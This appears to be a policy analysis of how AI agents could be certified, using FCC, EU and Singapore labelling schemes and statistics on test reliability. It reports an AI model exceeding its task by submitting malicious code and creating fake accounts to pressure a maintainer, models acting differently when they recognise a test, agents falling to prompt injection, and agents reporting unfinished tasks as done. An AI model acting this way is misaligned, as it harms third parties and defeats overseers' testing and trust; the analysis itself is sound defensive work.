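The household assistant would probably go on sale in Europe with only its maker's own assessment. If it falls into the default class, its maker can assess it alone. If it counts as a smart home assistant, which is in class I, the maker can also do so once ETSI's draft becomes a harmonised standard. That draft has detailed tests for PINs but none for prompt injection, so making it an official standard could remove the outside check for class I products without adding the test an agent most needs.

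### The same test with different results

TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, told the FCC that a reliable test should "always offer the same outcome when a product is tested in the same condition". The FCC quoted this comment with approval when it decided that NIST's broad criteria needed detailed standards to support them. The comment is not a rule, but the American scheme depends on repeatable results because many laboratories will test products, and a label would mean little if a maker could get a different result by choosing a different laboratory.

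Testing a product before certification assumes that it will behave the same way afterwards. A camera usually does. If it accepts the password "admin" today, it will accept it tomorrow and in another city. An agent may not, because a language model normally chooses its words partly at random, and one different word early in a task can lead to a different tool call. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw such variation in July 2026 when it gave several models the same cybersecurity challenge, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

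Nine of those ten runs involved one model, Claude Mythos 5, which attempted the challenge 43 times, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is a rate of about 21%. If every run carried that risk independently, an inspector would have missed the problem about half the time with three runs and roughly 10% of the time with ten.

A laboratory can remove some of this variation by fixing the model's random choices. That makes a trial easier to repeat, but customers don't use the assistant with those choices fixed, and the result still applies to only one email. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ different 20-word emails. Most would be nonsense, but no laboratory could test even the sensible ones. A camera's login page is easier to test because the software sorts all possible passwords into two groups, right and wrong, and the laboratory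 can test both.

Laboratories could still agree on a failure rate. Suppose an agent follows the instructions in 1% of hostile emails and two laboratories each send it 300. Each would expect three failures, but one laboratory could easily see one failure and the other five. A scheme for agents would therefore have to specify the number of trials and the acceptable rate, and treat differences of this size as normal.

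### What 300 clean tests show

If the assistant passes every trial, the laboratory can work out how high its failure rate might still be. Let p be the chance that the assistant fails one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

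p ≈ 3 / n

After 300 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. An assistant that failed 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but 300 trials can't show that.

The table shows what could happen if the assistant encounters 1,000 hostile web pages after it goes on sale and its failure rate is at the upper bound.

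| Clean trials before certification | Upper bound on failure rate | Expected failures in 1,000 hostile pages | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | about 100 | almost certain |
| 300 | 1% | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 10% |

The laboratory would need about 58,000 clean trials to show with the same confidence that the assistant has at least a 95% chance of getting through all 1,000 pages safely. Software could run that many, but the maker would have to pay for the model each time, and somebody would have to write enough different attacks, because slightly reworded copies of one email are not independent trials.

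A rule that allows no failures also rejects some good products. An assistant with a 0.1% failure rate would fail a 300-trial test about a quarter of the time. Its maker would want to try again, but repeated attempts weaken the test. An assistant with a 1% failure rate has a 5% chance of passing on a single attempt, but about a 50% chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

The FCC requires a manufacturer that reapplies after a refusal to have corrected the faults and to disclose the earlier refusal. This is only a partial remedy, because a manufacturer that runs the test several times in its own laboratory before applying has no refusal to disclose. A laboratory that tests an agent should have to register each series of trials before starting it and report every series.

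### Attackers who adapt

The 3/n calculation assumes that the pages the assistant visits after certification resemble those in the test. An attacker has an incentive to make them different, and can buy the certified assistant and test hostile pages on it in private. If each new wording has a 1% chance of working, the attacker has an even chance of finding one that works within 69 attempts, and a 95% chance within about 300. The attacker can then publish only the wording that worked. The assistant's failure rate on that page might be 50% or 90%, even though the laboratory correctly reported an upper bound of 1% for the pages it tested.

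Public competitions have produced some of the largest measurements of how easily attackers can make AI agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on one in which participants submitted 1.8 million attacks against 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios. More than 60,000 of the attacks, or about 3%, made an agent break its rules, for example by disclosing protected data or making a forbidden transaction. The researchers then tried the most effective attacks on 19 models. Nearly all of the agents broke most of their rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

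Another competition tested whether agents would follow instructions hidden in material they read, such as emails and documents. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least resistant.

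In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) compared fixed attacks with attacks adapted to each of 12 published defences. The defences were meant to stop prompt injection and jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its developer's rules). Most had originally shown attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

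Newer models have replaced many of the ones tested in these studies, so the percentages are a poor guide to any assistant now on sale. The difference between fixed and adapted attacks matters more for certification, because a published list of test emails is a fixed attack. The maker can train or filter against the list until the assistant passes, and an attacker can read it to see what not to try. Keeping the list secret and changing it often would help, but makers would then find it harder to see why a product failed or to challenge the result.

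A certifier could instead hire skilled attackers and report how much effort they needed. A statement that a team of three found no working attack in ten days would be more informative than a pass mark, provided every assistant faced a team of similar skill. There is no common specification for such teams. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked writing one for top-tier attack testing as the field's second most cost-effective priority. Three of the paper's authors work for a company that sells this kind of testing, but the need is real, since Singapore's level 4 also depends on the tester's skill.

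### The UK institute's replay

In the worst run of AISI's July incident, Claude Mythos 5 tried to reach its goal through a real software project unrelated to the challenge. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm. The model exceeded its task while pursuing the goal the testers had given it. This was not prompt injection, because nobody had planted a hostile instruction.

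AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) examines why this happened. During a long task, an agent's software periodically condenses the earlier work into a summary for the model. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and let the model continue. A simulator without internet access supplied the results of the model's tool calls, so the model could not harm anyone.

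With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%), though with so few samples the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Operators would normally put such an instruction in their own prompt, where it might work better than in a summary. The written prohibition made attacks less frequent, but a firewall rule would have blocked the connection in all 25 samples.

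Six of the seven models the researchers compared often continued the attack in circumstances where, when asked directly, they said it would harm real people. An assessor therefore can't learn what an agent will do by interviewing it. A maker can face penalties for answering an ETSI questionnaire falsely, but a model's answers about its own conduct come with no such assurance.

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and tested eight models in them to see whether the incident was a one-off. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside its task, and examined the models' written reasoning to see why they stopped when they did.

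| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason in the model's reasoning for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
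| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Two models have a clean record, but GPT-5.5's is less reassuring. It mostly stopped because an attack looked too difficult, so it might behave worse in an easier scenario. A certifier who saw only the percentages would miss this difference and give both models the same mark.

### Models that recognise a test

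Anthropic's newer Claude models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they also mentioned much more often that they might be in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether they would stay within their limits. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs. Models that recognised such a test generally didn't attack, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

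Recognising a simulation can also make a model behave worse, because it may attack an imaginary target more freely than a real one. GPT-6 Astra concluded in 89% of its runs that the results of its tool calls were fabricated, which makes its 32% hard to interpret. It might do less harm outside the laboratory, or it might mistake a real target for a simulated one, as Mythos 5 did in July.

Certification tests are especially easy for an agent to recognise because they use invented shops, new mailboxes and repeated attacks, and a published standard would describe them in detail. In 2015 American regulators disclosed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. An agent could also learn to behave differently during tests because its training included many safety tests, even if nobody intended it, and its maker might not know.

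A laboratory could make tests harder to recognise by using realistic mailboxes with years of ordinary messages and hiding one attack among hundreds of routine errands. This would cost more, and newer models might still recognise the test. The laboratory could also check the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, and report clean results with such signs separately from those without. Järviniemi and colleagues had access to the full reasoning of every model they studied, but a start-up that rents its model often sees only a summary, so it would need the model developer's help to supply this evidence. Reasoning that shows no suspicion would also be weak reassurance, since a model need not write down everything that affects its behaviour.

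### Testing the limits without the model

None of these problems affects the payment limit, because the host's ordinary code decides whether to make a payment. The laboratory can test that code by replacing the model with a small program that sends the host whatever tool calls the inspector chooses, as if an attacker had taken complete control of the model. The host either refuses a forbidden call or carries it out. The result should be the same every time, because the test includes no model that could detect it or be manipulated.

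For the household assistant, the inspector might try:

- a payment of €100, which should succeed, and one of €100.01, which should not;
- a payment of 101 in another currency, or of a negative amount;
- a third payment of €100 on one day, which would exceed the daily limit of €200;
- a payment to someone the owner hasn't approved;
- a request to delete a message, using the read-only mail tool;
- two payments of €100 at the same instant, when only €100 of the daily limit remains.

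The last test checks for a common programming fault in which the host checks both payments before it records either, so each appears to be within the limit and both go through. This fault depends on timing and may not show up on every attempt, so the inspector should read the code as well as run it. If the code uses one comparison for every payment above €100, the inspector also doesn't have to try every amount.

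For the most important limits, a certifier could ask for formal verification, a mathematical proof that the code can't break a stated rule. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked this ninth in importance among AI security priorities. Formal verification would be practical for a few hundred lines that enforce payment limits, but not for a whole browser. The proof would also cover only the rule as written. If the rule caps each payment at €100 but doesn't limit the daily total, an agent could still overspend by making many smaller payments.

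A certificate should keep these results apart from estimates of what the model will do.

| Claim about the assistant | How to test it | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| The host refuses payments above €100 | Forged tool calls and code inspection | A pass or a fail for that version |
| The host never opens the mailbox and the browser in one session | Forged tool calls and code inspection | A pass or a fail for that version |
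| The host asks the owner before paying an emailed bill | Forged tool calls | A pass or a fail for that version |
| The owner notices a wrong payee in the request | Trials with people | An estimated rate |
| The model ignores instructions in a hostile email | Many independent trials and skilled attackers | An estimated rate for those attacks |
| The model stays within its task when the task is hard | Many realistic trials | An estimated rate, in doubt if the model recognises the test |

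The tested limits also show how much the uncertain estimates matter. With a daily limit of €200, a model that obeyed every hostile instruction could still spend €73,000 a year at shops the owner had approved, if nobody noticed. A monthly limit of €400 would cap that spending at €4,800 a year, whatever the model's failure rate, and an inspector could test it the same way as the daily limit.

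## Labels, levels and public registries

Buyers and online services need a way to find out whether the household assistant has passed its tests. For an agent, a public registry like the one behind the Cyber Trust Mark's QR code would matter more than a logo, because a shop or bank could check the registry each time the agent connected.

### The American mark and its registry

The Cyber Trust Mark is pass or fail. The logo and the QR code must appear together, and the FCC wants shoppers to see them before opening the box. Logitech complained that another code would crowd the packaging and that cashiers might scan the wrong one. The FCC kept the code because a product's status can change while boxes are still on the shelf. The code links to a registry entry, which can show that a product has lost its approval after the logo was printed.

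Each entry names the product, its manufacturer, the label administrator that approved it and the laboratory that tested it. It gives the date and current status of the approval. It explains how to change the default password, set the product up securely and get updates. The manufacturer must give the date until which it promises to fix critical vulnerabilities, or state that the product has no support. It must also disclose whether it keeps an inventory of the product's hardware or software components. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, still lists these ten items as required fields, and FCC staff can add others.

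The FCC kept the list of fields short to avoid overwhelming buyers. It left out unpatched vulnerabilities after CTIA, a wireless industry group, and Garmin warned that publishing them would help attackers. It also left out an expiry date. Buyers in British research were unsure what such a date meant, and buyers in an Australian study thought the device would stop working on that date. No field covers the servers a product contacts or the data it collects, which would be among the most important facts in an agent's entry. The FCC may add privacy information later.

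Manufacturers supply the information through a common software interface rather than a central database, because the FCC accepted that a single registry would be too complex and costly. Under the rules, a manufacturer publishes even the status of its own approval, though a label administrator must ensure that the required information is available. This arrangement is weak because a company that has lost its approval has little reason to announce it quickly.

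Software labels that makers fill in themselves have a poor record. In 2023 the Mozilla Foundation compared the data-safety labels of 40 popular Android apps with the apps' privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80% of them. The certifier should publish an agent's certification status and sign it digitally, so that the maker can't alter it.

Fake labels are another problem, because anyone can print a QR code that links to a convincing imitation of the registry. The FCC is considering ways to discourage counterfeits and may require the codes to link to a government-hosted address, according to Nextgov's *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026).

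### Pass-or-fail marks and levels

Canada's government asked the FCC for several levels instead of one mark. It argued that an easier first level would let small companies join, and that higher levels would give them a reason to improve their products over time. The FCC objected that a first level below the baseline would reward weak security, while one set at the baseline would be no easier for small companies to join. It also expected the public to learn a single mark more easily, and thought it could introduce one sooner.

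This answers Canada's point about small companies better than its point about improvement. The FCC expects manufacturers to advertise stronger security separately, but the programme wouldn't check those claims. A higher level lets a company prove that it has done more than the minimum.

Singapore's four levels mainly reflect how thoroughly someone has checked the product, not how much harm it can do. A lamp at level 4 may have had far more testing than a door lock at level 1.

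An agent's label would need to show what the agent can do separately from how well it has been tested. An assistant that only reads a calendar might reasonably rely on its maker's declaration, while one that can pay by card should have outside testing. If a single score combined power and testing, a buyer couldn't tell whether a middling score meant a harmless agent that nobody had tested or a powerful one that a laboratory had examined closely.

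### Recognition between countries

Levels also help countries match their schemes, so that a manufacturer can use one assessment in two markets. Under an agreement from October 2021, Singapore treats a product with Finland's cybersecurity label as meeting level 3, and Finland accepts Singapore's labels from level 3 upwards. A year later Singapore made a similar agreement with Germany at level 2.

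The American mark would be harder to match because it always requires a laboratory test. The United States couldn't accept Singapore's levels 1 and 2 without an exception to its own rules. According to the FCC, the US and the EU adopted a joint plan in January 2024 to work towards recognising each other's programmes. Japan has said it wants its scheme to be compatible with the American one. The ioXt Alliance, which now leads the American programme, expects to help reduce the differences between national schemes.

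Agents would need such agreements sooner, because an assistant sold in Singapore could order from a German shop on its first day, and the shop's software would have to interpret the foreign certificate. The countries would have to agree on a common way to describe permissions as well as on levels of testing, since one might certify a limit on each payment and another a limit on each day's total.

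### A programme that depended on one company

The FCC adopted its rules in March 2024 and chose UL Solutions, an American testing company, as lead administrator that December. Several administrators would approve individual products, but the lead had to recommend the standards, tests and label design, and decide which laboratories could take part.

In June 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, raised concerns about UL's ties to China, and the programme stalled while the FCC carried out a national security review. *Consumer tech group anticipates next steps in IoT cyber labeling program* (Friedman, 2025) reported that the review was nearing its end by mid-November. Carr wanted an administrator with a "pretty clean" record on ties to China. Anna Gomez, the only Democratic commissioner, doubted that the concerns justified a pause, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Seeking More Cyber Trust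 Mark Administrators*. UL withdrew in December.

The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026) announced on 13 April that ioXt, a non-profit that certifies connected devices, would replace UL. UL had already submitted a first set of recommendations, which FCC staff were still reviewing. The FCC opened a public consultation on 27 October and is taking comments until 23 December. Collins's *U.S. Cyber Trust Mark* (2026), an interview with ioXt's director of operations, reports that the FCC now expects labelled products by late 2027.

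UL's departure explains only part of the delay. The post of lead administrator was empty for about four months, but if the programme meets its new target, the first labels will come more than three and a half years after the rules. The FCC also took more than six months to start the consultation after appointing ioXt. Still, the vacancy exposed a weakness in the design, because the other administrators couldn't approve products without the standards that the lead was supposed to recommend.

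Funding is another weakness. The FCC doesn't pay ioXt, which "accepts the risk of loss". The administrators share the lead's costs and may charge manufacturers fees, but they can't approve any products yet. A company could easily decide that a role with early costs and uncertain income isn't worth keeping.

In July 2024, five months before it chose UL, the FCC asked for comments on how to withdraw an administrator's approval (FCC, 2024). Geller reported that in November 2026 it was still asking what should happen when an administrator leaves. A scheme for agents should settle this before appointing an administrator. If shops checked an agent's status at every connection, losing the only organisation that published it could stop every certified agent from working. Several organisations should therefore hold copies of the registry, and a public body should own the standards.

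### Whether labels change what people buy

Experiments suggest that labels can influence buyers, at least when people notice them. In *Which Privacy and Security Attributes Most Impact Consumers' Risk Perception and Willingness to Purchase IoT Devices?*, Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,371 people about individual facts that might appear on a device label. Participants generally recognised the facts that signalled more risk, such as the sale of their data to other companies. But a safer product didn't always appeal to them more, sometimes because the safety feature made it harder to use.

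A second experiment by the same researchers, *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* (2023), gave 180 participants a financial incentive to reveal what they would really pay. They would pay significantly more for better security and privacy. The premium was largest for cloud storage that didn't identify them and smallest for a second login step after the password, mainly because people found that step inconvenient.

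This result is discouraging for agents, whose best protections are often inconvenient too. The household assistant asks its owner to approve every bill that arrives by email. Buyers might prefer a competitor that never asks, because it would seem easier to use, even if both labels were accurate. A label can support the safer product, but only a compulsory baseline would prevent the competitor from omitting the approval step.

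In Britain, Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose between devices that differed in price, functions and security label. Their study, *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice and willingness to pay*, found that with two of the labels, people would pay as much for security as for better functions. People were also more likely to choose a device with a label than one without, except when the label implied weak security. This exception makes Canada's idea of an easy first level less attractive. If a low grade puts buyers off, a company that earns one under a voluntary scheme has good reason to leave the label off the box.

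All three studies showed participants security information directly, but a shopper comparing doorbells may look only at the price. The United States has no label uptake to measure, and Singapore's figures are inconclusive. Singapore had labelled roughly 200 products two years after launching its scheme, but it has required home routers to carry at least level 1 since April 2021, so the total doesn't show how many companies joined because their customers cared about security.

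Manufacturers also have legal reasons to hesitate. Wiley's *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* notes that the FCC declined to protect participants from lawsuits if a labelled product turns out to be insecure. An agent maker would take a larger risk by promising safety in general than by stating that its software refuses payments above €100, a claim it can prove.

### Who would read an agent's label

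A person buying a camera reads the label once, if at all, and usually keeps the camera for years. Someone buying an AI assistant might also look for a mark, but probably in an app store or on a website. An agent has no box, so the screen is the obvious place for its label. The FCC lets manufacturers show some of its compulsory labels on a device's screen, but has excluded the Cyber Trust Mark from that rule.

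A company choosing an assistant for 2,000 employees would want much more detail. Its security staff could read the whole permission manifest, compare it with company policy and block any version they hadn't approved. They have the skills and motive to use information most households would ignore. For such readers, the FCC lets manufacturers add a second registry page with technical details.

Online services would read the entry most often. A bank might deal with thousands of agents an hour and would have to decide whether to accept each payment request. Its software could apply a fixed rule, such as accepting payments only from agents whose certified daily limit is below €500. The software could check every request, and the bank would have a financial reason to do so.

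Other agents would also need to check certificates. Before the household assistant uses a grocery shop's MCP server, the assistant's host could look up the server's certificate. The host should do this rather than the model, because the host can check a digital signature. If the server's description includes the sentence "This tool is certified", the model reads it as ordinary text and may treat it as true.

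A voluntary certificate could become compulsory in practice. If the largest shops and banks refused every uncertified agent, a hobbyist who wrote a careful assistant for personal use couldn't buy anything with it, and a small company might not survive long enough to pay for testing. Services could reduce this harm by letting uncertified agents browse and fill a basket but requiring a person to complete the payment.

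### A registry entry for the household assistant

The table adapts the ten American fields to the household assistant and adds four. The details are invented.

| Registry field | Entry for the household assistant |
|---|---|
| Product name | Household Assistant, version 1.0 |
| Manufacturer | Example Home Software |
| Approval date and status | 1 March 2027; valid |
| Label administrator | Example Certification, with contact details |
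| Testing laboratory | Example Laboratory |
| Default password | None; each owner signs in separately, and the settings page lists every connected account |
| Secure set-up | How to lower payment limits and disconnect the mailbox |
| Updates | Automatic for the app and host; the maker announces any change of model |
| Support period | Until 1 March 2030 |
| Component inventory | Kept; the public entry names the language model and its version |
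| *Added:* permission ceiling | Reads mail but can't send it; pays at most €100 at a time and €200 a day, to approved payees |
| *Added:* combination rule | Never uses mail, browser and card together; asks before paying an emailed bill |
| *Added:* test results | Host refused all forged calls above its limits; model followed none of 300 hostile emails, so its failure rate on similar emails is probably below 1% |
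| *Added:* manifest | A link to the full file, with a digital fingerprint that reveals any alteration |

Naming an agent's model in a public registry goes further than the FCC's rules, which require a manufacturer to disclose only that it keeps an inventory of components. Garmin argued that publishing the inventory's contents could reveal business relationships and help attackers. That objection has some merit for a camera with hundreds of components, but an agent's behaviour depends so heavily on its model that a buyer can't interpret the test results without knowing which model the laboratory used.

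Most households would read very little of this, so a short label in the app store could give the two most important facts in plain words: "Reads your email. Can spend up to €200 a day."

### Checking the status at connection time

When the assistant connects to the grocery shop, the check could work as follows:

1. The assistant sends its certificate number and version, and signs the request with a secret key.
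2. The shop finds the matching public key in the registry entry and checks the signature, which shows that the request came from someone who holds the secret key.
3. The shop reads the current status and the permission ceiling.
4. The shop applies its own rule. It might take an order for €80 from an assistant with a valid certificate, but ask the owner to log in if the status is suspended.

Parts of this already exist. For example, OpenAI has signed the web requests of ChatGPT's agent mode since 2025 so that websites can identify the agent, but the signature doesn't include a certifier's assessment of it.

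The evidence is stronger for a cloud assistant, because its maker can keep the secret key on the company's own servers. An assistant installed on a home computer has to store a key there, where malware could copy it. Giving each installation its own key would limit the damage to one household. Connection checks would therefore work best for browser-based agents, which the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover.

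Looking up every connection would also put a heavy load on the registry. If a million assistants each made 50 connections a day, services would send it about 580 queries a second. If the registry failed, each service would have to either turn away all agents or accept them unchecked. Browsers faced the same choice with the certificates that identify websites. They usually accepted a site when the check failed, so an attacker who could block the check could defeat it.

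Websites can avoid this with a method called stapling, and agents could do the same. Once a day, the certifier would sign a short statement that version 1.0 is still certified. The maker would download the statement and give it to every copy of the assistant, which would present it to each shop. The shop could verify the signature without contacting the registry, so the registry's operator wouldn't learn which agents used which shops. However, an agent could keep its access for up to a day after losing its certificate. A statement that lasted only an hour would shorten that period but give the certifier less time to recover from a breakdown.

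A valid status, like a valid token, doesn't make an individual request safe. The shop learns the maximum the assistant should be able to spend, but not whether the assistant's owner wants the order.

### What a listing in an MCP registry guarantees

Developers already publish registries of MCP servers, but most were built to help people find tools. The official MCP Registry, which opened in preview in September 2025, stores descriptions of servers and links to where their code is hosted. Before listing a server, it checks that the publisher has the right to use the server's name, for example by confirming that they control the matching web domain or account on the code-hosting site GitHub. At launch, it didn't review code for security and left scanning to code hosts and other catalogues.

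That check is useful but limited. In September 2025 the security company Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, a program that let agents send email through the mail service Postmark, had been secretly copying every message to its developer. The first 15 versions had worked normally. Postmark had nothing to do with the program, and a name check could have shown a careful user that it wasn't the publisher, but the check wouldn't have detected the copying.

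Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolation, builds many of the servers in its MCP Catalog itself, signs them and includes an inventory of their components. A user can therefore confirm that nobody has altered a program since Docker built it, and can run it apart from the rest of the computer. But the signature doesn't show that the program was safe when Docker built it, and isolation doesn't stop a mail tool from misusing a mailbox the user has connected to it.

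Some marketplaces host the servers they list, which makes the marketplace itself a target. In October 2025 the security company GitGuardian disclosed a flaw in one of them, Smithery, that had exposed a credential with control over more than 3,000 hosted servers. Smithery had already fixed the flaw.

None of these listings certifies that a tool does only what its description claims, but a certifier could build on them. The official registry already has a standard machine-readable entry for each server, so certifiers could attach signed test results to particular versions. The household assistant's host could then refuse any server without a result for its current version.

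### One mark for different sets of tools

A camera does much the same job in every home, so one mark can describe it fairly well. The household assistant may have any combination of its three tools switched on, and Meta's Rule of Two treats one tool very differently from two or three. An assistant with only mail search switched on would carry the same logo as one with all three tools, although only the second needs the session rules and approval requests to be safe.

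The logo would still be accurate if the laboratory had tested those rules with every tool switched on, but it would become misleading if the owner added a tool the laboratory had not tested. Suppose the owner connects a messaging tool, and the manifest limits payments by added tools but not messages. A hostile email could then get the assistant to send private information from the mailbox to a stranger, and the logo in the app store would not change.

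A certification level wouldn't cover combinations of assistant and tools that the penetration testers hadn't examined. A level 4 assistant with an unknown messaging tool could therefore be more dangerous than a level 1 assistant without one.

A stricter baseline could help by requiring the host to treat each added tool as if it had all three dangerous properties, and to ask for approval before every use, until a certifier had classified it. An inspector could test that rule with an invented tool, without knowing what owners would later connect. The drawback is that a harmless weather tool would trigger the same approval requests as a messaging tool until someone paid to have it classified.

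The status could also change with the configuration. The app might show "certified" while the owner used only tested tools, and "certified, with one untested tool" after they added the messaging service. The host could include the same information in its signed requests, so that a bank could accept payments from the tested combination and ask the owner to confirm payments from any other. Someone who altered the host on an installed assistant could make it report a false list of tools, so the bank would still need its own spending limit.

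## Updates, incident reports and withdrawal of certificates

The laboratory tested version 1.0 of the household assistant, but the maker will keep changing the product after certification, and other companies will change the model and tools it depends on. Device schemes handle change through renewals, checks on products already on sale, and duties to fix and report security problems. These methods suit a camera, which changes rarely and mostly when its manufacturer decides to change it.

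### Renewal every three years

Under the FCC's proposal of October 2026, manufacturers would have to renew a product's certification every three years and show that the product still meets the programme's requirements, including any added since the last certification. According to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products*, a stakeholder committee had recommended five years to spare manufacturers the extra work. The FCC bureau in charge prefers three because threats to connected devices develop quickly, and a longer period could leave buyers with "outdated cybersecurity protections".

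The FCC also plans checks between renewals, and may check baby monitors, home security cameras and children's products more often. Geller reports that the FCC is asking how to handle complaints and products that no longer comply. In a separate notice about radio equipment, the FCC asked whether to focus its checks on devices whose power is closest to the legal limit. A scheme for agents could similarly focus its checks on the agents with the highest payment limits.

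The live version of a cloud-based assistant may differ from the one the laboratory tested, so the most useful check would be for an inspector to test the assistant through an ordinary subscription. With a test payment card, the inspector could find out whether it still asks for approval before paying an emailed bill.

### Support periods

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, which must last at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Before they pay, buyers must be able to see the month and year in which support ends. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years, or until support ends if that is later.

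The maker of the household assistant could meet these duties for the host, which is ordinary software, but it has much less control over a rented model. For example, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and withdrew it from its developer service 16 months later, in October 2025. At that rate, an assistant would need about four models in five years. A long support period therefore almost guarantees that the model the laboratory tested will be withdrawn while the product is still supported.

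### When a change requires a new assessment

Under the Act, a change after sale is a substantial modification if it affects the product's compliance with the security requirements in Part I of Annex I, or alters the purpose for which the maker assessed it. A security update that reduces risk without changing the purpose doesn't count, and a new interface language usually doesn't either. A new feature may well count, because it can give attackers another way in. The Act's recitals give the example of an application that gains a new input element and needs input validation. If the assistant's maker let it read text messages as well as email, that would also add a new input, and validation can't make that input safe.

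Nannini and colleagues describe a related test in the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product law. A software change makes something a new product if three conditions hold:

- it alters the original functions, type or performance in a way the first risk assessment did not anticipate;
- it changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk;
- someone then supplies the modified product or puts it into service.

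The first condition rewards makers for anticipating many changes. If the assistant's risk assessment states that the maker may switch models, a switch no longer counts as unexpected. That is reasonable if the maker has tested several models and set a maximum failure rate for any replacement, but much less so if the assessment only reserves the right to switch.

Adding an agent to an existing product can also take the product outside the standard its maker relied on. In April 2026 Nannini and colleagues reported that ETSI's working group had agreed to exclude browsers with AI agents from its browser standard, because there was too little experience with them to standardise them. Under that exclusion, a browser maker that added an agent in an update might no longer be able to assess its own product, and might need a notified body to assess the new version.

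### Changes without a new sale

The assistant's maker can replace the model without changing the host. The €100 payment limit still works, but the new model may follow instructions in hostile emails more or less often than the old one did. The maker can also edit the model's standing instructions. Changing "check prices at three shops" to "avoid unnecessary delays" takes a minute and alters no program code, but it could change thousands of purchases.

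Other companies can change the assistant's behaviour too. Suppose the grocery shop rewrites the description of its ordering tool to ask for the customer's recent emails "to personalise offers". The model reads that description and may comply. MCP lets a server notify the host that its list of tools has changed, but the host doesn't have to seek new approval. To guard against such changes, a host could store a digital fingerprint of each description and block the tool whenever the fingerprint changed. This check would miss a change to the tool's code if the description stayed the same. The fake Postmark tool began copying its users' mail after a code change of this kind.

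Memory can change how an agent behaves even when nobody has released an update. A hostile email might lead the assistant to save a note that its owner has approved all invoices from a certain company, and that note could affect a payment months later. Guidance from Spain's data protection authority, which Nannini and colleagues summarise, treats lasting memory as a high-risk feature. The authority wants companies to separate it by user and activity, limit how long they keep it and make it erasable. These privacy measures would also help against such attacks, because a note that the host deletes after 30 days can't influence next year's purchases.

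Three years is long compared with how often these products change. OpenAI launched its coding agent Codex on 16 May 2025 with the model codex-1, and released four successors by 18 December. The gaps between releases were 122, 59, 6 and 29 days, or 54 on average. At that pace, OpenAI would release about 20 new models during a three-year certificate. Users can sometimes stay on an older model for a while, but a laboratory that tested only at renewal would miss nearly all the new ones.

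### Drift that nobody can trace

The AI Act's definition of substantial modification also depends on whether the provider foresaw the change. Nannini and colleagues apply it to agents that adapt while in use. An agent that chooses among documented tools, or learns within one session, is behaving as its provider planned, as long as the provider tested and documented that behaviour. An agent that keeps training on its users' data may need a new assessment. The hardest case is an agent that gradually moves away from its assessed behaviour, for example by accumulating memory or finding new ways to combine its tools.

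Nannini and colleagues start from the provider's duty to show that a high-risk system still behaves as it did when assessed, which requires being able to detect a departure. An agent's behaviour already varies from run to run, so a single odd action may be ordinary variation or a lasting change. The provider can't tell which without a record of the tools, memory and rules in force at the time. They conclude that a provider in this position can't meet the requirements on human oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring, and so can't lawfully put the agent on the EU market.

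The reasoning is sound, but it covers only high-risk systems, which excludes the household assistant. It also depends on when the duties apply, and in March 2026 both the European Parliament and the Council backed postponing many of them until December 2027. And a provider can make drift traceable. The paper's remedy is to save dated copies of the agent's tool list, memory and rules, compare its behaviour with the original assessment, and reassess it when the difference passes a set threshold. The records must come from the systems the agent acts on, because agents have reported finishing tasks that they had not finished.

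Even with good records, a provider can't compare every sequence of tool calls an agent might make before and after a change. With three tools and ten steps, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sequences, so the provider can check only a sample.

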